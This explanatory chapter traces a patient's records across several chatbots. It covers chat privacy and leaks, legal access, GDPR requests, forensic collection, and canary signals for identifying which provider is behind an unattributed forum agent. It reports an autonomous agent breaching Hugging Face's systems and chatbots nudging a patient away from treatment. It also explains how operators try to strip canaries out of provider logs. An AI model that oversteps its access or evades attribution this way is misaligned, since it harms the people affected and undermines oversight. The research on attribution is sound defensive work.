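For ordinary chatbots, a reasonable compromise would be to let users choose how long their text is kept, give them hashes they can check later, and offer a button that stops deletion immediately. Users should not need a lawyer or proof of harm to use the button, because a person in month nine may have only a vague suspicion. Sealed storage seems worth offering to people who ask for it, such as patients who want a relative to be able to check on them. Imposing it on everyone would mean keeping chats that users had deleted, which members of the public objected to in 2025.

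## Protecting archives of intimate conversations

As long as a provider keeps Mira's chats, people other than her investigator may read them. Her search history for the same eighteen months would contain the name of the supplement and perhaps a query about side effects. Her chats might also contain her reasons: the drug leaves her too tired to work, her mother died while taking something similar, and she hasn't told her husband that she skips doses.

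A user may volunteer some intimate details, and the chatbot could ask for the rest. Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts* cites a legal expert who considers chat logs unusually revealing because the back-and-forth can make a person's thinking explicit.

The app's memory condenses these conversations. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the app copies stored details into new conversations, so they can end up in several places, including hidden steps that the user never sees, which makes them hard to delete. A thief with Mira's full archive would have to read hundreds of chats, but twenty lines of memory might be enough to learn that she distrusts doctors, worries about money and mostly writes after midnight.

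When a person uses AI agents, the archive can also include material she never typed. Abdalla warns in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI tools connected to email or a browser may have access to private messages, screenshots and login details.

### Thieves and unlocked databases

In April 2026, a breach at MyLovely.AI, a service for sexual content and AI companions, exposed the data of more than 100,000 users. Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed* (2026) reports that nearly 70,000 of the leaked prompts could be linked to specific user IDs. The leak also included email addresses, and people discussed it on a cybercrime forum. Someone who matched an address to a name could use the leaked data for blackmail.

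Chat & Ask AI, whose developers claim more than 50 million users, passes users' questions to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that the developers had misconfigured Firebase, a Google platform for building apps, so that almost anyone could register as an authorised user and read the stored data. The researcher who found the flaw, and reported it in January 2026, said he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. The files contained complete chat histories, the time of each chat and the model each person had used, which are much the same records that Mira's investigator would request from a provider.

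The weak point there was a company between the user and the model's developer. 302.ai, another such intermediary, left 17.6 million files in publicly accessible cloud storage, including over 144,000 chat logs, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. Some logs contained home addresses and birth dates. The case became public in October 2026. The researchers who found the files had no evidence that criminals had taken them, but outsiders usually can't see who else has downloaded a file.

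To test directly for leaks, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to popular AI services between July and November 2026, with unique web addresses and fake login details planted in them. Strangers opened the addresses and used the logins, according to BagheeraAltered (2026), in the newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*. The two million in the headline is the number of prompts Dragos sent, not the number that leaked.

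Security looks especially weak in companion apps. Biometric Update's *Aura breach and AI companion app flaws sharpen privacy fears* reports that the security company Oversecured examined 17 popular Android companion apps and found flaws in ten that could expose users' conversations. These findings don't show that anyone stole conversations, and Oversecured has a commercial interest in finding such flaws.

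### Chats that users published by accident

By August 2025, search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, traces this to the "share" button, which created a web page for each shared chat and let search engines index it without warning users. The chats included medical and psychological questions and at least one password.

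OpenAI had tried a similar feature, but users had to opt in and were shown a warning. Google still indexed over 4,500 of those chats, some highly personal, and OpenAI withdrew the feature. The warning may well have helped, but we can't prove it by comparing the two numbers because the services differed in other ways.

Sharing a link is also the obvious way to save a chat or send it to a relative, but downloading a copy is safer. If Mira had used Grok's share button to email herself a worrying answer, she could have made it public.

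### Police, opposing lawyers and people at home

Police usually start with a suspect and ask a company for that person's data. They can also start with particular words and ask the company who typed them, which Abdalla calls a reverse search. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant for user data from OpenAI. Pfefferkorn (2025) analyses the warrant in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. The administrator of websites that hosted child abuse material had shared ChatGPT prompts with an undercover officer, and investigators used the prompts to try to identify the account holder.

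Abdalla considers the request properly limited but warns that governments could misuse the technique. Mira's investigator might want something similar, such as a list of everyone chatbot C had told to stop treatment. A government could use the same kind of search to find everyone who had asked how to get abortion pills, a question the digital rights group EFF gives as an example of a sensitive prompt.

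Government requests to OpenAI for chat content rose from 13 in the second half of 2024 to 75 in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to 62 of the 75 requests. Anthropic received two content requests in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts. These figures exclude US national security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges. The Chat & Ask AI leak exposed hundreds of thousands of times as many people as the 84 accounts in OpenAI's disclosures.

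How much protection US users have against such requests is unsettled. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* calls it an open question whether the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, covers AI chats. EFF argues that it does and that police need a warrant.

In a civil lawsuit, the other side can demand chats as well. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a teenager who sued four social media companies over addiction and harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a chat in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome. If Mira sued provider C, its lawyers could search her chats with A and B for other reasons she stopped her treatment.

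Others can often get a person's AI conversations without asking the provider. Digital Trends recounts a Missouri case in which a man let police search his phone after someone damaged 17 cars. They found that he had asked ChatGPT whether investigators could tell he was responsible. In an employment dispute, one side used ChatGPT conversations about recovering deleted emails to argue that the other had withheld evidence. A partner who knows Mira's passcode could read her chats, and a provider's transparency report would not include this. If she used a work account, her employer might be able to export them.

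### What the provider does with them

Providers also look through chats themselves. OpenAI's software flags conversations that suggest danger, and staff may then review them. OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to harm his former girlfriend. Police found that he had been sending her anonymous messages, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026 to stalking and making electronic threats. According to TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree*, police charged a Florida woman in October after Anthropic's staff reviewed her chats with Claude, which she had reportedly used as a diary.

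OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether referrals are increasing. They also can't tell from the total how many were mistaken. Some referrals probably protect people, as the stalking case suggests, but a provider can make them only if it can read its users' chats.

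Advertising is a less defensible reason to read these conversations, though Zweifel-Keegan writes that some developers seem to be considering it. The People-First Chatbot Bill, a model law from the Consumer Federation of America, addresses using a chatbot's inferences for advertising and classifying users' personalities when they haven't asked for it. Inferences deserve that attention because they can show why someone might buy a product. A supplement seller, for example, would pay more for the note about Mira's distrust of doctors than for her searches.

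### How much personal information helps a persuader

Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports that GPT-4 with those facts had an "81.7% higher chance" of increasing a participant's agreement.

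The figure refers to odds, relative to a human opponent who lacked the personal facts. If that human would have moved 50 people out of 100, GPT-4 would have moved about 64. The gain reflects both the personal facts and GPT-4's skill at debating. Without the facts, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant.

Hackenburg and Margetts tested the effect of tailoring on its own in a larger experiment, in which GPT-4 wrote political messages for 8,587 people and used personal details to tailor some of the messages. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not measurably more persuasive than the rest. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also notes that large studies have found little benefit from tailoring once the generic prompt is strong. Tailoring could still help in a live debate, because a debater can use a personal detail to answer an objection, which a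 single message can't do.

Tailoring can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and messages personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. A seller who relied on an outdated memory of Mira might therefore do better with a generic advertisement.

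These experiments gave the persuader a few facts about a stranger, so it is hard to extrapolate from them to eighteen months of confessions. With Mira's archive, a persuader would know which arguments she had already rejected and whose opinion she trusted. Knowing this might make the persuader much more persuasive, or it might add little because a good generic argument already achieves most of what is possible. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for systematic tests of personalisation and for studies that follow people over time, which could help settle the question.

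The experiments also didn't test what a seller could gain by choosing the audience, because the researchers chose it. Anyone with a large chat archive could pick out, say, 500 patients who were doubting their treatment and write to them in the week their doubts peaked. This could work even if every patient got the same message, so small effects from tailoring don't make the archive safe.

### What the protections can do

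| Protection | Thief who copies the provider's database | Court order to the provider | Partner with Mira's unlocked phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| History encrypted with a key only Mira holds | Gets unreadable text | Yields unreadable text and perhaps dates | Can read it |
| Storage only on her device | Finds no chats | Yields no chats | Can read it |
| Access logging | Can read it, but may leave a trace | Yields the chats | Can usually read it unnoticed |
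| Ban on secondary use | Ignores the ban | Depends on the exceptions | Ignores the ban |
| De-identification | Can read it and may work out who she is | May fail to find her chats | Sees the original |

Encryption is harder for chatbots than for messaging apps. Only the sender's and recipient's phones need to decrypt a message, but a chatbot has to process a user's question to answer it. The provider can encrypt the stored history with a key kept on the user's phone, but each conversation still has to be decrypted while the model works on it. One approach is to do this in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer designed to keep even its operator out.

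OpenAI has said it plans to protect chats from its own staff while letting automated systems escalate serious threats to a small team of reviewers. Barczentewicz, in *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*, asks whether that detection would run on the user's device or in a trusted execution environment, and recommends outside audits. If reviewers can read a flagged chat, the provider has some way to access the text, and users need to know what can open it. Encryption that gave the provider no way in would also shut out Mira's family, unless she had shared the key.

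Storing chats only on the user's device removes the central database that thieves want, but police can seize the device and apps can leak the chats. Oversecured found a flaw in one companion app that could let an attacker steal the chat database on the phone.

Access logs mainly protect against misuse by a provider's own staff. An employee who looks up a former girlfriend's chats should expect a colleague to notice, but only after he has read them. Letting users see the log for their own chats would also help, since they might recognise a suspicious visit that nobody at the company would question.

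A ban on secondary use binds only those who obey the law, but that should include most advertisers and large providers. The ban could also be worded too narrowly. Zweifel-Keegan warns that rules about a chatbot's inputs and outputs may miss the layers between them, which could include the stored inferences advertisers would want most.

De-identification works poorly on conversations because the identifying details are part of the story. Suppose Mira lives in a city of 300,000 people and has an illness that affects one person in 3,000. About 100 people in the city have it, and about 50 of them are women. If one woman in 50 is a teacher, and Mira mentions her pupils, she is probably the only match, assuming these facts are roughly independent. Someone could still identify her if her name were deleted. A program could also delete the city, the illness and the job, but then an investigator couldn't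 judge whether the medical advice she received was dangerous. The 20 million chats that OpenAI had to produce needed court-imposed limits on their use as well as de-identification.

### A legal privilege for AI chats

A legal privilege lets someone keep certain communications, such as a client's conversations with a lawyer, out of court. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a privilege for AI chats because people confide in chatbots much as they do in doctors and lawyers.

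Existing privileges offer little help. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, a defendant tried to exclude legal questions he had asked Claude, which he said he had planned to share with his lawyer. The judge refused, mainly because Claude is not a lawyer. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) reports that commentators are divided. Those who favour protection mostly argue that Claude is a tool, like a notepad or Google Docs. On that view, Mira would be preparing notes for her lawyer, and Claude's replies would not change that.

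That argument covers only legal advice, while Altman's proposal would also protect her chats about her illness. The best reason for this protection is EFF's warning that people who fear exposure may stop asking for help. But a chatbot provider is not a therapist, even if its product sounds like one. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* describes the critics' reply that privileges usually protect professional relationships in which someone has a duty of confidentiality.

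A broad privilege could also protect the provider. Legal experts interviewed by Mashable raised this objection, noting that OpenAI was fighting court demands for its logs when Altman took up the idea. In Mira's lawsuit, the chatbot's replies would be the main evidence of what provider C had done. If C could invoke the privilege, it could cite her privacy to hide its own conduct.

Giving the privilege to the user alone would mostly solve this, because Mira could waive it. But it would not help her get other patients' chats, which might prove that chatbot C had often discouraged treatment. A strict version of the privilege could also have kept the threats in the Florida stalking case out of court.

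According to EDRM's *Against an AI Privilege*, the law professor Ira Robbins prefers narrow laws for areas such as crisis support and mental-health self-help, combined with short retention periods. Narrow laws seem the better option, provided that users can always release their own chats. With short retention, Mira would lose the evidence from her third month.

### Keeping the analysis away from the persuader

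A program that searched Mira's archive for manipulation would mark the weeks when her trust in her doctor fell, the arguments that moved her and the hours when she was most receptive. Her investigator could use the results to decide which chats to read first. A supplement seller could also use them to plan a sales pitch, and would find them more useful than the raw chats because the analysis would already be done.

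Storing the chats without the analysis is therefore safer. An investigator with Mira's permission could run the analysis when a case opened, ask narrow questions such as when chatbot C first advised her to stop treatment, and delete the results when the case ended. The chatbot Mira still uses should never receive those results as memory, because it could learn which arguments persuade her. For questions about many users, a provider could return a count and release names only under a court order.

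The drawback is that she gets no warning in month nine if the analysis is only run in month eighteen. A warning system would have to watch her conversations continuously and so keep some profile of her weaknesses up to date. That profile would probably be least dangerous on her own phone, in software that she can inspect and switch off and that sends nothing to the provider, though her husband could still find it there.

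## Collecting a person's records once something has gone wrong

Mira's investigator starts work on 31 October 2026, the last day of her eighteenth month. The oldest chats that provider A still has are from the beginning of October, and A will delete them within a day or so. Saving the October chats from the screen would take an evening, but if the investigator begins by writing to each company and waits a month for replies, A could delete them all in the meantime.

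### The order of work

The quickest steps come first, because they also save the records that expire soonest.

1. List every AI service that Mira may have used.
2. Turn off automatic deletion wherever she can.
3. Copy what is on her screen, phone and computer, starting with chatbot A.
4. Request an export from each account.
5. Send each provider an access request for the records that the export leaves out.
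6. Send preservation requests to the providers, the forum and the search company, asking them to keep records without handing them over yet.

The preservation request to provider A should go out on the first day, regardless of this order, because it takes ten minutes to write.

Mira probably won't remember every service she tried in eighteen months. Her email may contain sign-up messages and login codes, and her bank statements will include subscriptions. A list of the services she used should also cover work accounts and apps that run on another company's model. It may still miss some chats. OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* explains that people can use ChatGPT without logging in but have to sign in to save a conversation.

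Apps other than chatbots also delete records. Mira's messaging app may erase her friend's messages after a week, and her browser may clear its history. She should also avoid closing accounts or resetting her phone, even if she wants to be rid of them.

Someone should copy the chatbots' memory before anyone questions them about what happened, because questioning them may change it. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 4.64% of 7,051 updates. So if the investigator asks chatbot C why it praised the supplement, C may rewrite its note about Mira's distrust of doctors without being told to.

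### Copying the phone and computer

For *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) simulated an investigation in which they used ChatGPT to write a fake bank email and then removed the app. They copied the computer's disk and its working memory, whose contents are lost when the computer shuts down. Text from the email was still in the working memory after they removed the app. Traces of ChatGPT also remained in the Windows registry, a database of settings, after they switched the computer off.

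If Mira used a desktop app and the chats are important, she should therefore leave the computer running until a specialist has copied its memory. She shouldn't expect too much from this, though, because the researchers used one machine, knew what they were looking for, and did not test encrypted drives.

They hashed each piece of evidence when they collected it and kept a chain of custody, a record of who handled the evidence and when. Mira's family can do a simple version of both by hashing each export on the day it arrives and writing down who downloaded it.

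The device matters most if the person ran a model on their own computer, because then no provider has a log. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) compares copies of a disk made before and after installing software that runs models locally, to identify the files each program creates. Some prompts may exist only in working memory.

For work accounts, which records survive may depend on settings the employer had already chosen. According to Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, August 26 2026* (2026), a new guide to OpenAI's business services covers the logging a company has to switch on before an incident.

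### What an access request can reach

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain a copy of the personal data that a company processes about them. They can also ask why the company uses it, who has received it and how long the company will keep it. Unlike the portability right in Article 20, this right also covers data that the person didn't provide. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. A chatbot's replies about Mira's treatment seem at least as closely connected to her.

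The files ChatGPT users can obtain contain more than OpenAI's export page mentions. Dash and colleagues worked with files that 80 users had obtained under the right of access. The conversation data included each message's time, the model used, the status of each response and a link to the parent message. It also recorded new memories, so an investigator could find out when the chatbot saved a memory and which message prompted it. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues collected files from 300 users, about half of them in the United States, so ordinary users can evidently obtain their files.

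Some useful records are not in the conversation file. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) says that the company collects IP addresses, device names, and the dates and times of access, and that it keeps a record of each request to delete personal data. Mira could ask her providers for similar records and for the items below.

| Ask for | What it could establish | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory, with earlier versions | What chatbot C had noted about her before it praised the supplement | The provider kept only the latest version |
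| Hidden instructions on particular dates | Whether the company told the chatbot to promote supplements | The provider calls them a trade secret, or not her data |
| Dates and times of access | Whether the export lacks some chats | The provider has deleted them |
| Deletion requests | Whether someone using her account erased something, and when | The record may not include the erased text |
| Safety flags and staff reviews | Whether the provider noticed a danger | The provider says disclosure would help people evade its filters |

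Hidden instructions are the hardest item to get, but they are worth requesting. Zweifel-Keegan thinks a developer probably stores the hidden parts of a chat in some form, depending on its retention strategy. The case for requesting records of staff reviews is stronger, because in 2023 the Court of Justice held that a bank's customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, though not normally which employees.

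The request should include every email address and phone number that Mira used to sign up, and ask which of them the company searched for. In *My CCPA Dialog With OpenAI*, Breunig (2023) describes a request he made under California's privacy law. OpenAI told him that it had searched its training data for his "verified personal data", but he had not verified any, so he had to guess what it had searched for.

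Under the GDPR, a company has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. California allows 45 days, extendable by another 45, and most other US states with comprehensive privacy laws set similar limits. Many states have no such law, and there is no general federal right of access. A provider that met any of these deadlines could still reply after A's October chats had expired. A careful company would preserve the data when the request arrived, but Mira should ask for that explicitly.

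### Refusals and long waits

A company can ask for proof of identity and can withhold material to protect other people or its trade secrets. These reasons for withholding might justify removing a passage, but would rarely justify refusing everything. The company can also reject a request that is "manifestly unfounded" or "excessive", although the GDPR does not define those terms, according to National Law Review.

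The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the second ground in March 2026, in a case where a man requested his data thirteen days after subscribing to an optician's newsletter. The *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) allows a company to refuse a request made solely to claim compensation for an alleged GDPR infringement, but the company must prove the abusive intent. HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive* lists the time between a person giving their data and requesting it among the relevant circumstances.

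A provider might cite this judgment against anyone planning a lawsuit, but it would be a poor argument against Mira, who used the chatbots for eighteen months and wants to know what they told her. In 2023 the same court held that a patient could obtain his dental records free even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. According to E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages*, the 2026 judgment also confirms that a breach of the access right can itself lead to damages, so refusing her could be costly.

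Delay may be a bigger problem than refusal. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a person who sent OpenAI an access request in June 2023 and received a copy of their data in October 2024, almost sixteen months later. The regulator closed the complaint in May 2025. Part of the dispute was about training data, which OpenAI said it does not index by person. It could search that data for an email address but could not find every passage about someone. Mira should therefore request her chats and account records separately from any training data, so that a dispute over training data doesn't delay them.

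An April 2024 complaint by the privacy group noyb, about a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT got wrong, has taken even longer. According to Verdict's *ChatGPT hit with GDPR complaint*, noyb alleged that OpenAI supplied his account data but not what the model had ingested about him. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed the complaint as pending in late 2025.

Companies may also reply by pointing to their export tool, as Google did when a user wanted data from a podcast service it was closing. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) for that case treats the complaint as resolved after the user did not respond further. If provider C gives Mira the same answer, she should reply before the regulator's deadline with a list of what the export lacks. Both Irish complaints ended without a ruling, so neither record settles whether hidden instructions count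 as personal data.

Preservation requests should name the account, the dates and, for the forum, the thread. An ordinary letter doesn't always oblige a company to stop deleting records. In the US, such a letter can help show that the company knew a lawsuit was likely and so had a duty to keep evidence, but a forum that Mira doesn't plan to sue may ignore the letter. US police can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and can renew the request.

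The letter should also ask whether a court order already covers the account. OpenAI began keeping deleted chats in mid-May 2025 but did not tell users until 5 June, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, so a user may not know that a deleted chat still exists.

### When the person has died or cannot ask

If Mira dies, her family's right to see her records will depend heavily on where she lived. The GDPR does not cover the dead, but it lets each country make its own rules about their data. In Italy, relatives can exercise a dead person's right of access for family reasons that deserve protection. French law lets people leave instructions about their data, and otherwise gives heirs access mainly to settle the estate. Denmark protects the data for ten years after death, but that doesn't by itself entitle the family to read it. British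 data protection law covers only the living.

Inheritance law may offer another way to get these records. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the parents of a dead 15-year-old had inherited her contract with Facebook, including access to her messages. The parents wanted to know whether she had killed herself. The same reasoning could plausibly cover a chatbot account. Access to one raises fewer concerns about other people's privacy because the other party is a machine.

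Most US states have a law on executors' access to digital accounts. An executor can usually get the content of a dead person's electronic communications only if that person consented, but can get other digital files more easily. It is unclear which category chatbot conversations belong to. Mira's family might find it easier to get hers if a court decided that they were not communications with anyone.

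On its help page, OpenAI tells relatives how to stop a dead user's subscription and request deletion of the account, but it doesn't offer them the chats. A family that requests deletion could lose the evidence within 30 days. Anthropic's consumer terms treat the account as a licence, not property, according to the personal blog veda.ng, which is a weak source for a legal point. Some other technology companies have clearer policies. GitHub, which hosts software projects, for example, will discuss an account's content with next of kin or a successor whom the user named in advance. Chatbot providers could also let users name a successor.

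Even a lawsuit may not give a parent full access. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after using Character.AI. She told a US Senate hearing that she still could not see the messages he wrote in the minutes before his death (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Her lawyers had read them, but she said Character Technologies, the chatbot's developer, claimed the messages were trade secrets.

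If Mira is alive but too ill to act, someone with a power of attorney or a court appointment can usually make requests for her. Mozilla, for example, accepts an authorised power of attorney for an incapacitated user. But a person who makes a bad medical decision hasn't necessarily lost the capacity to decide. If Mira refuses to share her chats, her husband can keep the messages she sent him and encourage her to save her own records. Guessing her password could break the law and would also give a provider grounds to challenge the evidence.

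### Checking for gaps

Once the files arrive, the investigator has to check what is missing, and can start by counting the chats in each week. If Mira usually wrote to chatbot C four times a week and the export contains nothing for three weeks in August, she may have been on holiday. But if the access records include eleven visits in those weeks, someone has probably deleted chats, or she used a temporary mode.

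The links between messages provide a stricter test. Chatbot C's reply of 14 November had the identifier `c7-0042`, and its parent was `c7-0041`. If no message in the file has the identifier `c7-0041`, Mira's question is missing. The investigator can check every message this way in a few seconds with a short program. The check won't detect a conversation that is missing entirely, because nothing in the file would link to it.

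Other chats, or the chatbot's memory, may still refer to the missing chat. Mira might write "you told me last week that I could stop", or the memory might contain a note that matches no surviving conversation. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories they studied were based directly on what the user had said, so an unmatched note is a good reason to look for a missing chat. But the chatbot may also have inferred or invented the note.

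Screenshots can differ from an export for innocent reasons. Mira may have photographed a reply that she later regenerated, so the investigator should check every branch of the conversation before accusing anyone of tampering. Dates can also differ because of time zones. If the export uses universal time, a reply logged at 11.30 p.m. in November will show the next day's date on a phone in Paris.

The investigator should also list the model used for each reply and mark every change. If chatbot C's model label changes on 3 November, between the warning and the praise, the provider's release notes for that week become relevant. The hidden instructions or the safety filter can change even when the label stays the same.

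### Mira's exposure record

The investigator can now draft the exposure record. Confidence is high if the provider's own file contains the words or two people hold matching copies, medium if there is a single copy that somebody could have edited, and low if there is only an indirect trace.

| Date | System | Content | Source of evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Chatbot A | An answer about replacing treatment | Mira's paste into chatbot C | Medium |
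| Rest of May 2025 to September 2026 | Chatbot A | **Unknown** | None: provider A deleted the chats | **Gap** |
| October 2025 | Chatbot C | A warning against the supplement | Provider C's file | High |
| 14 November 2025 | Chatbot C | "Many people do well on the supplement alone" | Provider C's file | High |
| January 2026 | Chatbot B | Reassurance about side effects | Mira's screenshot | Medium |
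| February 2026 | **Unknown chatbot**, through her friend | An answer with no warning | Both friends' phones | High for the words |
| March 2026 | Forum account, **system unknown** | Arguments for the supplement | Mira's saved thread and the forum's copy | High for the words; **source is a gap** |
| April 2026 | AI search summary | **Wording unknown** | Her query in the browser history | Low |
| May to October 2026 | Chatbot B | Agreement with her decision | Provider B's export | High |
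| October 2026 | Chatbot A | Advice on doses | Screen copies and provider A's export | High |

Chatbot C's praise in November is the earliest harmful reply that the investigator can fully document, but chatbot C is also the only chatbot whose provider kept records from the first year. Chatbot A may have said the same thing in June 2025, or may have warned her repeatedly. The table is therefore not enough to blame chatbot C, and the investigator should leave the long gap in it rather than shorten the timeline to the months with evidence.

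New evidence could still fill some gaps. Her friend's chatbot account may still hold the original answer, with the warning and the model's name. Most of the chats with A are probably lost unless a backup or a court order preserved them. The forum account is more promising because its posts survive and the agent may still be active.

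## Finding the provider behind an agent that gave no identifier

Mira argued with the forum account in March 2026. The forum still has the account's posts, the time of each one, and an email address that may not identify anyone. The provider of the agent's model has other records, including the agent's instructions and the customer account billed for the session, but nothing in the posts links them to the forum's records. Without that link, even a court would not know which provider to order to hand over its log.

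*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem agent attribution. Even companies with skilled security staff can struggle with it. In July 2026 an intruder got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. After reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events, Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent was responsible but did not know which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents on 27 June. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some login credentials it had come across, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked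 them, and only then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

Mira can't count on a coincidence like that, because the forum agent's provider probably isn't investigating anything.

### Planting a signal in the thread

Chocron and colleagues propose to connect the two halves with a canary, a distinctive signal in something the agent will read. On Mira's forum it could work like this:

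1. Mira or the forum reports the account to an authority, meaning a body that providers have registered in advance, such as a police agency.
2. The authority writes a post containing the signal, and the forum puts it in a thread that the agent keeps returning to.
3. The forum's software notes when the agent's account loads the post.
4. The authority asks each likely provider to search the sessions that were active around that time.
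5. A provider that finds a match looks up the customer account. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or give the account details to the authority where the law allows.

Tracing an agent through a signal in a post doesn't require an identifier or the operator's cooperation. To answer the post, the agent normally has to send its text to the model, so the signal ends up in the provider's log with a time and an account. A watermark, which the provider instead puts into the model's output, could at best show which model wrote the agent's posts.

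A lexical canary is an exact string that the provider can search for in its logs. For example, a moderator might ask whether anyone has tried the batch marked KV-7731-Q. If the string is random enough, no unrelated session should contain it. Planting a string may not be necessary, because a long enough passage that the agent has already read can serve the same purpose. One of Mira's replies from March might work, if the provider still has its logs from that month.

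A semantic canary is a feature of a message's meaning or style, such as an unusual topic or a habit of speech. For example, the moderator could write as a retired beekeeper who keeps returning to what things cost. The provider looks for these features with a classifier, a program trained to recognise them. They can survive rewording, but any one of them will also turn up in ordinary conversations. The authority therefore picks several at random from a longer list, and the provider reports a match only if it finds a minimum number of them in one session.

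Signals are hardest to remove when the agent needs them to do its job. For example, an agent can't give a sensible answer about a batch if it never sees the batch number.

### Detection and false matches

Chocron and colleagues tested conversations, web pages and an agent that attacked practice websites. The table gives some of their results for semantic canaries that nobody tried to remove.

| Setting | Signals planted | Matches required | Marked sessions found | Unrelated sessions matched |
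|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one chats | 20 | 7 | About 100% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | Nearly 100% | None in about 7,000 |
| Attacks on practice websites | 5 | 1 | 100% | Close to none |

Exact strings did even better in the conversations, identifying almost every marked session with almost no false matches. On web pages, their success depended on placement, because many agents simplify a page before passing it to the model. A made-up order code in the visible text survived on about 99% of pages under six methods of simplification, and on 80% when a language model extracted the content. Strings in hidden parts of the page often disappeared, so a forum should put its canary in the post itself.

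The conversation tests covered 21 harmless and 21 malicious scenarios, including fake forum personas. Forum threads gave broadly similar results to chats, but the threads contain more text, so unrelated ones had more chances to match. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote the conversations, so no live agent chose which threads to visit. The practice website tests used a working agent but had only 45 runs for each semantic test.

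Some operators will try to keep such signals out of the provider's log. When this was tried in the conversation tests, exact strings became unreliable, but combinations of semantic signals still identified most sessions. These attempts also made the agents worse at their work. In one set of attacks on the practice websites, the agent's success rate fell from 51% to 9%, but in another it fell only from 42% to 31%. I suspect a forum agent would lose less than a hacking agent, because a vague, friendly reply about nutrition may still persuade someone.

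The 1% rate of false matches is a problem when a provider has many sessions to search. If there are a million in the search window, about 10,000 sessions that have nothing to do with Mira will match.

Requiring more matches reduces that number quickly. In a larger test, with 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations, Chocron and colleagues set the false-positive rate for each signal at 0.5%. With *k* signals, a minimum of *m* matches and a false-positive rate *p*, and assuming that the signals occur independently, the chance that an unrelated session matches is:

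```
P = Σ C(k, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(k − j),   summed from j = m to k
```

For nine signals and a million unrelated sessions, this gives:

| Matches required | Expected false matches |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 44,000 |
| 2 | About 880 |
| 3 | About 10 |
| 4 | About 0.1 |

The real numbers could be much higher than the independence assumption implies, because people who write about illness also tend to write about doctors and money, so the signals will cluster. Chocron and colleagues also note that the frequency of each signal alone doesn't determine how often the signals occur together. A stricter threshold also misses more of the sessions it is meant to find. Against the most resistant operators in the larger test, raising the number of required matches from two to four roughly halved the share of sessions found.

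If several sessions match, the provider ranks them and its staff review a short list. Chocron and colleagues don't intend the protocol to trigger automatic penalties. For Mira's forum, trying a random string first would be sensible because it takes little effort and rarely matches the wrong session.

The search itself looks practical. In tests with 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the tokens that providers already store was about twice as fast as searching ordinary text. A million sessions would take about 77 times as long as 13,000 on the same computer, but a provider can divide the work among many computers. It also needs to search only the sessions in the time window, however many years of logs it keeps.

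### From a matching session to an author

A match proves that a session received the marked text, but not that it wrote the agent's posts. Mira might paste the whole thread into chatbot C and ask who is right, or another reader's assistant might summarise it. Either session would also contain KV-7731-Q.

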